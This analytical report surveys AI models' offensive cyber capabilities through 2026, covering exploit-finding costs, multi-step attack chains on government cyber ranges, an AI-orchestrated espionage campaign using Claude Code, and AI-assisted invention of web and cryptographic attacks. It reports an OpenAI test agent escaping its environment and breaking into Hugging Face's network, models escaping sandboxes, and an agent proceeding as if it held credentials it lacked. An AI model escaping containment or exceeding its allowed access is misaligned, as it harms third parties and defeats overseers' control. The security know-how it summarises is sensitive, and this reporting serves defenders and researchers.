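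Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate assessment in which human experts supervised Astra but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections. Investigators then noticed that the test copy lacked some defences of the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat those.

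OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 is the largest with published costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that mattered for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group searched that code and returned 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines, and the last group built exploits for 948 separate flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine, known as "root" access. Some used methods that outside specialists had not seen before.

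By the end of the ten-day project, Linux's maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and another 299 were under public discussion. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* concludes that not all of the flaws were new. If other people were finding the same flaws at the same time, an attacker who found one could not count on it staying secret for long.

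In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model helped to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also improved further that month.

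### What a search costs

The most serious flaw that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They report that the run that found it cost less than $50. But it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

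If one run costs *c* dollars and has a probability *p* of finding the flaw, the average cost of finding it is *c* divided by *p*. Fang and colleagues calculated their costs this way. Each GPT-4 run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so an exploit cost $8.80 on average. For the OpenBSD flaw, runs averaged about $20 and one in a thousand succeeded, so finding it cost about $20,000 on average.

Even that is uncertain, because one success is weak evidence of the true probability. If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, about 37% of thousand-run searches would miss it. The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings, so it cost a few hundred dollars per finding for someone who would be satisfied with any of them. Someone who needed that particular flaw would have had to pay for the whole search.

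The same choice between counting runs, flaws and exploits affects the other published figures.

| Search | Total cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 known flaws with descriptions, GPT-4 (Fang and colleagues) | $3.52 per run | $8.80 per exploit |
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview (Carlini and colleagues) | Under $20,000 | Under $50 for the one successful run |
| 21 Windows patches, Mythos Preview (Xiao and colleagues) | $15,700 for the exploits | About $2,000 per exploit |
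| Linux kernel, October 2026 (Help Net Security) | $1,213,430 | $1,279 per exploit |

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easy to mistake for the cost of finding one flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report, or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed with the same flaw. The final cost $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Divided among the 72 different flaws that the teams found, that is roughly $5,000 each, including the cost of patches and duplicated work.

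Costs have fallen quickly where they can be compared. Enter.co's *OpenAI* reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 Linux exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per exploit was nearly 60% lower three months later.

OpenAI compared its costs with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a comparable Linux exploit. The difference matters because a criminal who might once have paid tens of thousands of dollars for an exploit could now make one for far less. OpenAI also used the contest prices to value its 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, but that total means little because no contest would buy so many at those prices.

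All these figures cover computing but not the people who check the results, which can be the larger cost for defenders. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, found a common kind of access-control flaw for about $0.17 each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of flaws found, was 39%. If those two shares were equal, about six in ten reports would be wrong. If an expert paid $50 an hour, the rate Fang and colleagues assume, needed half an hour to check each report, checking would then cost about $64 per real flaw, nearly 400 times as much as finding it.

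Better models raise fewer false alarms but produce so many reports that people cannot keep up. Anthropic's public record for 2 November 2026 lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real, which largely meets critics' request for the rate of false reports. At one working day each, checking all 37,966 would take about 150 experts a year. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without an outside check, and maintainers had patched 629.

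A report can also describe a real flaw but overstate its severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed that rating for only 62.4%. The share of reports confirmed as real also varies between projects. Live in the Future reports that the maintainer of curl, a heavily reviewed file-transfer tool, confirmed one of five reports from Mythos Preview and considered it minor.

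Maintainers have to deal with all this on top of reports from everyone else. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

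Attackers avoid much of this work. They do not have to write a careful report, agree on a severity rating or produce a patch that breaks nothing else. To check an exploit, they only have to run it on their own copy of the software. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI had to treat those 20 as errors and add another check, although they would still have given an attacker root access.

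But attackers can't simply buy what Anthropic and OpenAI used. Both companies restrict their strongest security models to approved customers and block many security requests in their public models. Models that anyone can download have no such controls. Drew Dennison of Semgrep told SC Media, around the release of GPT-5.6, that downloadable models were catching up at finding flaws but that none came close to Mythos at producing working exploits. The low prices therefore show what a well-equipped attacker could do, and what many more may be able to do once downloadable models improve.

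### New ways in and the steps that follow

Cheap zero-days give attackers new ways to break into systems, but may change little about what they do afterward. As with the two-factor bypass, an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw usually still has to take steps that existing rules can detect.

Carlini and colleagues partly support this view. They describe the exploitation methods that Mythos Preview used as well understood, even where the flaws and combinations were new, and they think today's attacks are fundamentally similar to those of 2006. They add that most human attackers also reuse known kinds of vulnerability. The 948 Linux exploits only work for an attacker who already has an account on the machine. An attacker might get one by phishing, which Techzine expects to remain a leading way in however good AI becomes at finding flaws. Anthropic's advice to defenders in May included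 familiar measures such as two-factor authentication and comprehensive logs, because these help whichever flaw the attacker uses.

An attacker with enough new entry points can skip some of the later steps. Intruders steal administrators' passwords because the first account they control usually lacks the access they need. The FreeBSD flaw gave complete control of the server from the start, so an attacker exploiting it would not have needed a password. OpenAI's researchers warn that on a system without the latest patches, defenders should treat an ordinary account as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. A rule that detects password copying from memory will miss an intruder who doesn't need to steal passwords.

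Sabotage can need even fewer steps. An attacker who wanted to take a company offline could have used the OpenBSD flaw to crash its machines remotely and repeatedly, without logging in or running a program on them.

How many steps an attacker can skip depends on where the target is. If a company keeps its customer records on an internet-facing server, one serious flaw in that server may be enough to reach them, and defenders may have nothing to detect except the server sending out far more data than usual. If the attacker has to get through several machines to reach the records, they need a working exploit for each one, or have to go back to stealing passwords and using the company's own management tools.

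## Combining known steps into new attack chains

An attacker who has to cross several machines needs a series of steps that fit together. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper about planning attacks for defence exercises, reports that planning these steps has taken specialists up to 30 person-months. If AI can plan them in hours, attackers could take a different route through every network without inventing any techniques.

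Attackers combine steps at two scales. Inside a single program, they join small effects called primitives, such as reading or changing memory that should be off limits, until they can run their own code. Across a network, they join whole techniques, such as stealing a password from one computer, using it to log in to a second, and finding an account there that controls a third.

### Why most possible chains fail

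MITRE's catalogue lists 227 techniques for company networks and cloud services. If an attacker could use any of them at any time, there would be 227 × 227 = 51,529 possible sequences of two steps. The number of sequences is the number of techniques raised to the power of the number of steps, so there would be about 603 billion sequences of five, and attackers would not run out of untried ones. Inventing one more technique would add about 13 billion five-step sequences, or 2%, while adding a sixth step would multiply the total by 227.

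Nearly all of these sequences are useless, because each step works only if its conditions hold when the attacker reaches it. For example, a stolen password doesn't help on a machine that doesn't accept it. If only one technique in 20 would work at any given moment, a random five-step sequence would work about once in 3.2 million tries. That would leave roughly 190,000 working sequences out of the 603 billion, and many of those would achieve nothing useful. The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration, but the odds fall steeply as sequences get longer, whatever the exact share.

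A network's layout adds more possible chains, since an attacker can use the same technique on many machines and accounts. SpecterOps (2026), a US security company, estimates that a large organisation may have billions of attack paths. Many of these probably differ only in the machines and accounts they pass through, so defenders may be able to close large numbers of them at once by removing a permission the paths share.

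Intruders choose a step that seems to lead from their current access towards the goal, try it, and then reassess, rather than working through every possibility. Each step involves planning, which is choosing what to do, and execution, which is making it work on a particular machine. Even rare execution failures add up over a long chain. If each step works 95% of the time, an attacker will finish a 32-step chain in only 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to 72%.

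Noticing and fixing mistakes helps even more. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can retry each failed step once would finish the same chain in 92% of attempts. This assumes the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, and retrying doesn't help an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake.

### Joining flaws inside one program

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic's models did on three tests of exploit writing. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 now-fixed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it. Software then checks which of 16 capabilities the model achieves, from reaching the flaw to running arbitrary code inside V8, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab. To get that far, it must escape a sandbox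 that separates a web page's data from the rest of the engine's memory.

Starting a chain was much easier for most models than finishing one. Every model in the test could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made progress turning them into primitives. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox in more than half of the 41 cases and ran its own code in 21. Only one other model ran its own code, for two flaws, and it needed a proprietary scaffold.

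The published exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had once discussed the plan behind this exploit with the person who wrote an earlier one, and they had dismissed it as too complex. So the idea was not new, though the model found no public description of it.

The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. With some standard defences switched off and two hours for each task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases. In another 69, nearly a third of its successes, it gained the same access through a different flaw. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases and used a different one in 21. If the conditions were similar, GPT-6 Cyber's much higher success rate on the same test in November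 suggests that models have improved a great deal since.

The third test simulates thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

Anthropic tested its own models, although ExploitBench's creators checked those results. The models started the first two tests with a known flaw, so those scores mostly measure how well they could build on it. A new chain inside a program, like a single new flaw, may not change what the attacker does next.

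### Planning and execution across a network

In 2025, AI agents were still much better at single steps than at long sequences. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes an April contest where AI teams did about as well as human teams on easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but fell far behind them on challenges that took several steps.

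Later that year, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared how well ten professionals and AI agents found vulnerabilities in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave each professional a student-level account and paid them $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. They scored the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor keeps a task list and assigns jobs to other agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submission.

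The scores combined the technical complexity and severity of each finding. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second with 95 points, behind a professional who scored 111. Its findings were more severe than the winner's but less complex. Two of its 11 reports were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

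The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex and none when it ran inside a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. Yet on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent. ARTEMIS helped the model organise a long job rather than adding to its knowledge of security, while Codex marked the job complete in under 20 minutes. Another agent, Incalmo, followed a rigid order of tasks and found nothing.

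Still, Lin and colleagues scored each flaw separately, so an agent could do well without chaining flaws together to reach a particular target. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and were watching for accidents, so the test doesn't show whether the agents could have avoided detection.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) separated planning from execution more directly in *Autonomous Adversary*. They built a small Windows company network, gave each agent control of one machine, and told it to reach a protected file on another. Some agents followed a plan written by an expert, and some wrote their own plan from background information. The rest had full autonomy: they got only the goal and had to explore the network themselves. A second copy of the model judged whether each step had worked. The table shows the most steps any model completed in each condition.

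| Scenario | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Harder, with more moves between machines | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

These results are the best of several runs. The agents in the last two columns set their own steps, so their fractions aren't directly comparable with those in the first column. The autonomous agent that completed 16 of 20 steps never reached the file.

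Three of the five models finished the simpler scenario with the expert's plan, in 17 to 33 minutes. Only one of them reached the file when it had to write its own plan, so good planning helped. But in the harder scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten steps, even with an expert's plan. Mamun and colleagues conclude that agents often had a reasonable outline of what to do but couldn't carry it out reliably or check that it had worked. The agents made mistakes in commands and lost track of which machine they were using. One spent 29 minutes trying and failing to get new credentials, carried on as if it had them, and tried an old password that didn't work on the next machine.

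The run most relevant to new attack chains completed 19 of 20 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 planned to get an administrator's credentials but failed every time it tried. It then found another way to reach the file and read it, so even perfect protection of those credentials would not have kept the file safe.

Mamun and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and limited them to relatively few tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The longest run used about 1.25 million tokens, while tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have allowed 100 million.

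### AISI's range tests

The institute runs its tests on cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps.

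| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports the later results for The Last Ones and the result for Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it took models longer to solve than The Last Ones, which has 32. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a chain is. In April, Mythos Preview got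 stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment.

In both ranges, experts had laid out a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. Neither range had defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. These results show that a model can find and follow a long chain that somebody else designed, but they are weaker evidence that it can put together a chain that nobody had thought of.

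Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is a better test of that. It simulates a company doing confidential research, with three separately administered Windows networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software on its machines. AISI built it with SpecterOps and deliberately planted no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, and that AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

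The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier got the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

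The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Diario TI adds that AISI saw experimental tactics it had not seen before. Those tactics may not have been new to the world, but a chain can be new even if every step in it is familiar. The Astra models also completed every uninterrupted run, which suggests that the best models have largely overcome the unreliable execution that Mamun and colleagues found, at least when nobody is trying to stop them. Irregular found a similar improvement on its own test of complete attacks, where average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

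Some features of the test made the attack easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into other machines first. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it didn't work well in the simulation. There was no security team to respond to alerts, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The router error weakens the claim that the models beat the network as designed, although real companies misconfigure routers too.

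Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

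Outside simulations, a long chain is often unnecessary. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports a more serious incident that July, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

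### The GTG-1002 campaign

By then, attackers had used an agent to run chains of known steps against real targets. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

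The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to open-source security testing tools that Claude could operate directly. Claude explored networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data, deciding what to do next as it went. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People's share of the work may understate their effect on the outcome, since choosing the targets may take little time but matter a great deal.

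GTG-1002's techniques were unremarkable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques. Dozens of accounts that the study rated medium risk had profiles like GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. GTG-1002 still received the highest possible risk score, 100.

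### Whether orchestration is a new technique

Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because an agent linked the techniques and chose the next move without waiting for a person. They call this orchestration, and point out that MITRE's catalogue had no entry for it. An analyst who saw only a list of 30 techniques could have mistaken GTG-1002 for an ordinary attacker. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE. They wrote in June, before MITRE's October release added techniques in which attackers use AI.

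A list of techniques does miss something important. It was still unusual to hand live work inside a network to AI. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move between machines, and their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 overall. But the score is weak support for the argument because it partly measures how much the model contributed to the harm. An operation run mostly by AI will therefore score highly even if it does no more damage than a human team would have done.

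The counterargument is that every step is still a known one. Guru and colleagues matched every action in their data to existing entries. GTG-1002 logged in to machines remotely, exploited services inside networks and packed up data to steal, as human intruders have done for years. A rule that detects an unusual remote login works the same way whether a person or a model is logging in. The agents that Mamun and colleagues tested also left familiar traces, such as access to the memory of the Windows login process and logins with stolen password hashes. Standard security products look for both, although Mamun and colleagues did not check whether any would have raised an alert.

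Orchestration probably doesn't qualify as a new technique under MITRE's tests. It doesn't achieve any of the attacker's goals until it leads to some other action, and the model and scaffold it requires are usually on the attacker's side. Human groups also have someone who decides what to do next, and MITRE doesn't list that as a technique. It makes more sense to treat orchestration as a way of producing and running attack chains.

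A separate label could still be useful, especially to AI companies. Anthropic can see the prompts and the agent's repeated decisions, so it can look for orchestration directly. A victim sees only the resulting actions, perhaps at a pace no human team could sustain. A rule that connects dozens of minor alerts from different machines within a few minutes might catch such an attack, even if the steps come in an order nobody has seen before.

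Long chains also give defenders more chances to detect an attack. If each step independently has a 10% chance of raising an alert, an attacker will complete 30 steps without raising one only about 4% of the time, compared with 59% for five steps. A new exploit that lets an attacker skip steps can therefore matter more than an unfamiliar sequence. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company whose staff read alerts only in the morning could record every step and still respond too late.

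## Inventing a new class of attack

When an attacker rearranges familiar steps, defenders can still watch for each one. A new class of attack gives them fewer familiar steps to watch for. A class is a general method that works against many products because they share a weakness, so no single patch removes it. Some classes are new techniques in MITRE's sense, while others are only new ways of finding flaws that attackers then exploit with an old technique.

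### How often people invent techniques

MITRE's catalogue has grown from 96 techniques in 2015 to 706 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services. That is an average gain of about 53 entries a year, or about 27 per release at its current rate of two main releases a year.

Few of those 27 are likely to be inventions. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) reports that the October 2025 release added techniques for cloud databases, for the automated pipelines that build and release software, and for Kubernetes, which manages programs spread across many servers. According to MITRE's Robertson and Pennington, the previous release expanded the coverage of ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Many of these additions are probably old methods applied to newer systems. An entry can also be years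 newer than the method it describes, as with Kerberoasting.

Nominations for an annual list of new web attacks are a better guide to invention, though only in one field. James Kettle runs the list at PortSwigger, a company that makes software for testing websites. His *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* started with 121 nominations, and 103 remained after he removed work that was off topic, from another year or not innovative. *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025* had 63 nominations, about as many as in 2022 and 2023. So people seem to publish roughly 60 to 100 pieces of inventive web security research a year, and many refine an existing class of attack.

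Attackers have little need for most new techniques. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* ranks existing techniques by how often they appeared in real attacks from 2020 to 2024. Bringing tools into a victim's network ranked 8th, with a frequency of 20.75%. Clearing event logs ranked 15th, at 15.4%, and searching files for passwords ranked 99th, at 5.8%. Because the 99th technique was still more than a quarter as common as the 8th, an attacker who gave up the most popular techniques would have dozens of other well-tested ones to choose from, and learning one of those is usually easier than inventing a new one.

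### Where new techniques come from

One of the 2025 winners used a feature of HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web traffic, to explore networks behind a website. Kettle says old flaws tend to reappear in new code whenever a new protocol emerges.

Other inventions follow when an old technique becomes less effective. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, has become less useful as programmers have learned to prevent it. Alex Brown took second place with a general method for extracting data through a website's search and filter functions instead. The winner, Vladislav Korchagin, drew on SQL injection more directly. Attackers had long used error messages to learn about hidden databases, and Korchagin adapted that idea to the software that builds web pages from templates. The sixth-placed method began by accident, as a solution that the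 organisers of a hacking contest had not intended.

The list credits people with all ten winners. That is weak evidence about AI, because researchers don't have to mention any help it gave them, and the work predates the models of 2026. An even older study by Splunk tested three models from 2024. They gave accurate instructions for about 45% of the attack procedures tested, and Splunk concluded that language models had "yet to invent entirely new classes of attacks".

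### The HTTP Terminator

In August 2026 Kettle presented the HTTP Terminator, a system built to find out whether that was still true. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes how the system generates ideas for attacks and tries them on live websites. Kettle chose a class of attack he had studied for four years, so that he would notice if the system presented an old idea as new.

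The class is called HTTP desync. A large website often has a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers determine the end of a request differently, the back-end server can treat part of an attacker's request as the start of the next visitor's. The attacker may then receive a response meant for somebody else, sometimes containing login details.

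Before building the system, Kettle tested whether models could reinvent his unpublished method for revealing how a front-end server alters requests. The best models never proposed it when he asked a general question. They proposed it 5% of the time when he asked about a narrower problem and ruled out one unhelpful answer. When he added one of his older techniques as inspiration, the rate fell to zero because the models copied the wrong part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol later proposed the method 30% of the time with the same kind of help.

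If attempts are independent and a computer can recognise a good idea, a 5% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts. At a 30% success rate, nine attempts are enough. A 5% rate is of little use to someone who asks only once and can't tell good ideas from bad.

When Kettle simply asked a model for new desync attacks, it mostly produced old ones, some apparently taken from his own work. He got more variety by splitting 138 technical specifications into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences and asking for ideas based on one fragment at a time. This produced 30,000 different candidates.

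The system tried the candidate attacks on websites whose owners allow security testing. It sent a website an ordinary request, sent a candidate attack over a separate connection, and checked whether the response to the ordinary request changed. Any unexplained change counted, so the test could detect kinds of interference that Kettle did not know existed. The system found roughly 700 vulnerable targets.

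The most productive candidate came from a sentence about how to read one type of server response. Kettle would have ignored that sentence because desync attacks use requests. The attack the model proposed failed everywhere, but a simpler version worked on servers from several makers and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

These attacks were new procedures for a known class, and some of them revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities. The system also invented a procedure that made one form of desync attack much more reliable. Previously, attackers had to send a huge number of requests very quickly, which often failed and could take the website down. Kettle chose this problem, and an agent suggested 16 alternatives. The system tested all of them automatically, and one worked.

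### Shared-Parser Confusion

The best candidate for a new class came from asking why the attacks worked. For each successful attack, Kettle had a model suggest explanations and consider whether they implied anything beyond desync attacks. For the attack based on the rule for responses, the model suggested that servers were using the same code to read requests and responses. A server that did this could process a request using a rule meant only for responses. In some runs the model generalised further, proposing that a request could exploit any feature a server has for processing responses.

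Kettle saw that this went well beyond the original attack and that it explained odd server behaviour he had noticed. He looked for earlier descriptions and found only a partial overlap with work by the researcher Orange Tsai on one maker's server software. He called the new class Shared-Parser Confusion.

Kettle supplied the subject, the test and the question that led the model to the generalisation, and he recognised which of the model's suggestions mattered. He thinks neither he nor the model would have found the weakness alone. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". The company has an interest in saying so, but the description seems fair because the weakness can affect unrelated products.

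It is harder to call Shared-Parser Confusion a new technique. MITRE's existing entry for exploiting public-facing applications covers almost any flaw in them. Defenders also know how to stop the desync attacks that Kettle demonstrated, by no longer using the old HTTP/1.1 protocol between front-end and back-end servers. The case for a separate technique will be stronger if other researchers use Shared-Parser Confusion for attacks that need different defences.

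The rest of the search was less impressive. Kettle found that the model made useful small connections but, even after heavy prompting, struggled with larger ones that he could see. It proposed two more general kinds of attack, but nobody has yet shown that either can do real harm. The system also found signs of a new kind of desync, in which one request produces two responses, but couldn't exploit it.

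Luck also helped. The system found a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server after a model departed from its instructions and a random variation made its idea work. The system would have missed the result if Kettle had not recently widened the range of odd responses it reported. Accidents also help human researchers, as the contest entry shows, but a program that makes thousands of attempts has many more of them.

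### Forging RSA signatures

Cryptography suits this kind of search because a computer can often check an answer exactly. A forged digital signature either passes verification or fails. RSA, one of the oldest systems for signing and encrypting data, depends on two large secret prime numbers whose product is public. Most cryptographers assumed that forging a signature would require factoring that product to find the primes.

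People found a way round this before AI did. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) described a method for certain forgeries that was faster than any known way of factoring. In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, used an approach from 2007 to forge a signature for a 1,024-bit key. According to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), they wrote all the code by hand, and the calculation took the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core. Factoring the key would have taken 500,000 to a million core-years. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, thought AI and graphics chips would almost certainly reduce the cost further.

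Google DeepMind's agents did so within about two months. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments across many machines and fixed their own bugs. They repeated the forgery using 391 core-years of computation, about 3.5 times less than before. The calculation took 3.2 days instead of five months, but most of that speedup must come from using more hardware, up to 300,000 cores at once.

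The gain came mainly from faster code and better organisation of the work, not from a new way to break RSA. The result was a more efficient procedure for an attack that people had invented. Cryptographers from DeepMind, San Diego and Inria described the experiment, which used the same key and algorithm as the earlier one. It was slightly easier than a real attack because the agents worked with a software imitation of the signing device and a test problem they knew in advance.

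The same project may have extended the attack to more systems. The September method needed a device that would sign numbers exactly as the attacker submitted them. Most systems first add a fixed pattern called padding, which was supposed to make the attack impractical. DeepMind's version can get around one common type of padding if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the device signs. When the attacker controls less of the signed data, the researchers estimate that a new method needs about 1,600 times less computation than the previous algorithm, but nobody has run this method on keys of a realistic size.

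DeepMind's second result concerns factoring many keys. An attacker would do one large preparatory calculation, which takes about as much computation as factoring a single key, and then factor each key with about a thirtieth of the usual computation. Factoring 100 keys would then take about 4.3 times as much computation as one key normally does, instead of 100 times. This too is only a mathematical estimate, and the preparation alone would still take hundreds of thousands of core-years.

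In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) credits both improvements to the agents working with cryptographers, so it is unclear who had which idea. Both make known kinds of attack cheaper, and neither threatens the 2,048-bit keys that most systems now use.

A defender could also detect an attempted forgery by counting requests to the signing device. The attack needs about four billion, which would take 46 days at 1,000 requests a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, a well-run service should block anyone who tried this, but some organisations don't closely monitor the devices that hold their keys.

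### Attacks on newer cryptography

Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked more independently on two other systems in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model developed an attack on each for about $100,000, while people mostly managed the project, gave simple prompts and checked the results.

One target was HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. If breaking a scheme would otherwise take 2^128 operations, halving the key size reduces that to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had been a candidate to become an American standard, but according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), its candidacy ended on 29 July, the same month Anthropic published the attack.

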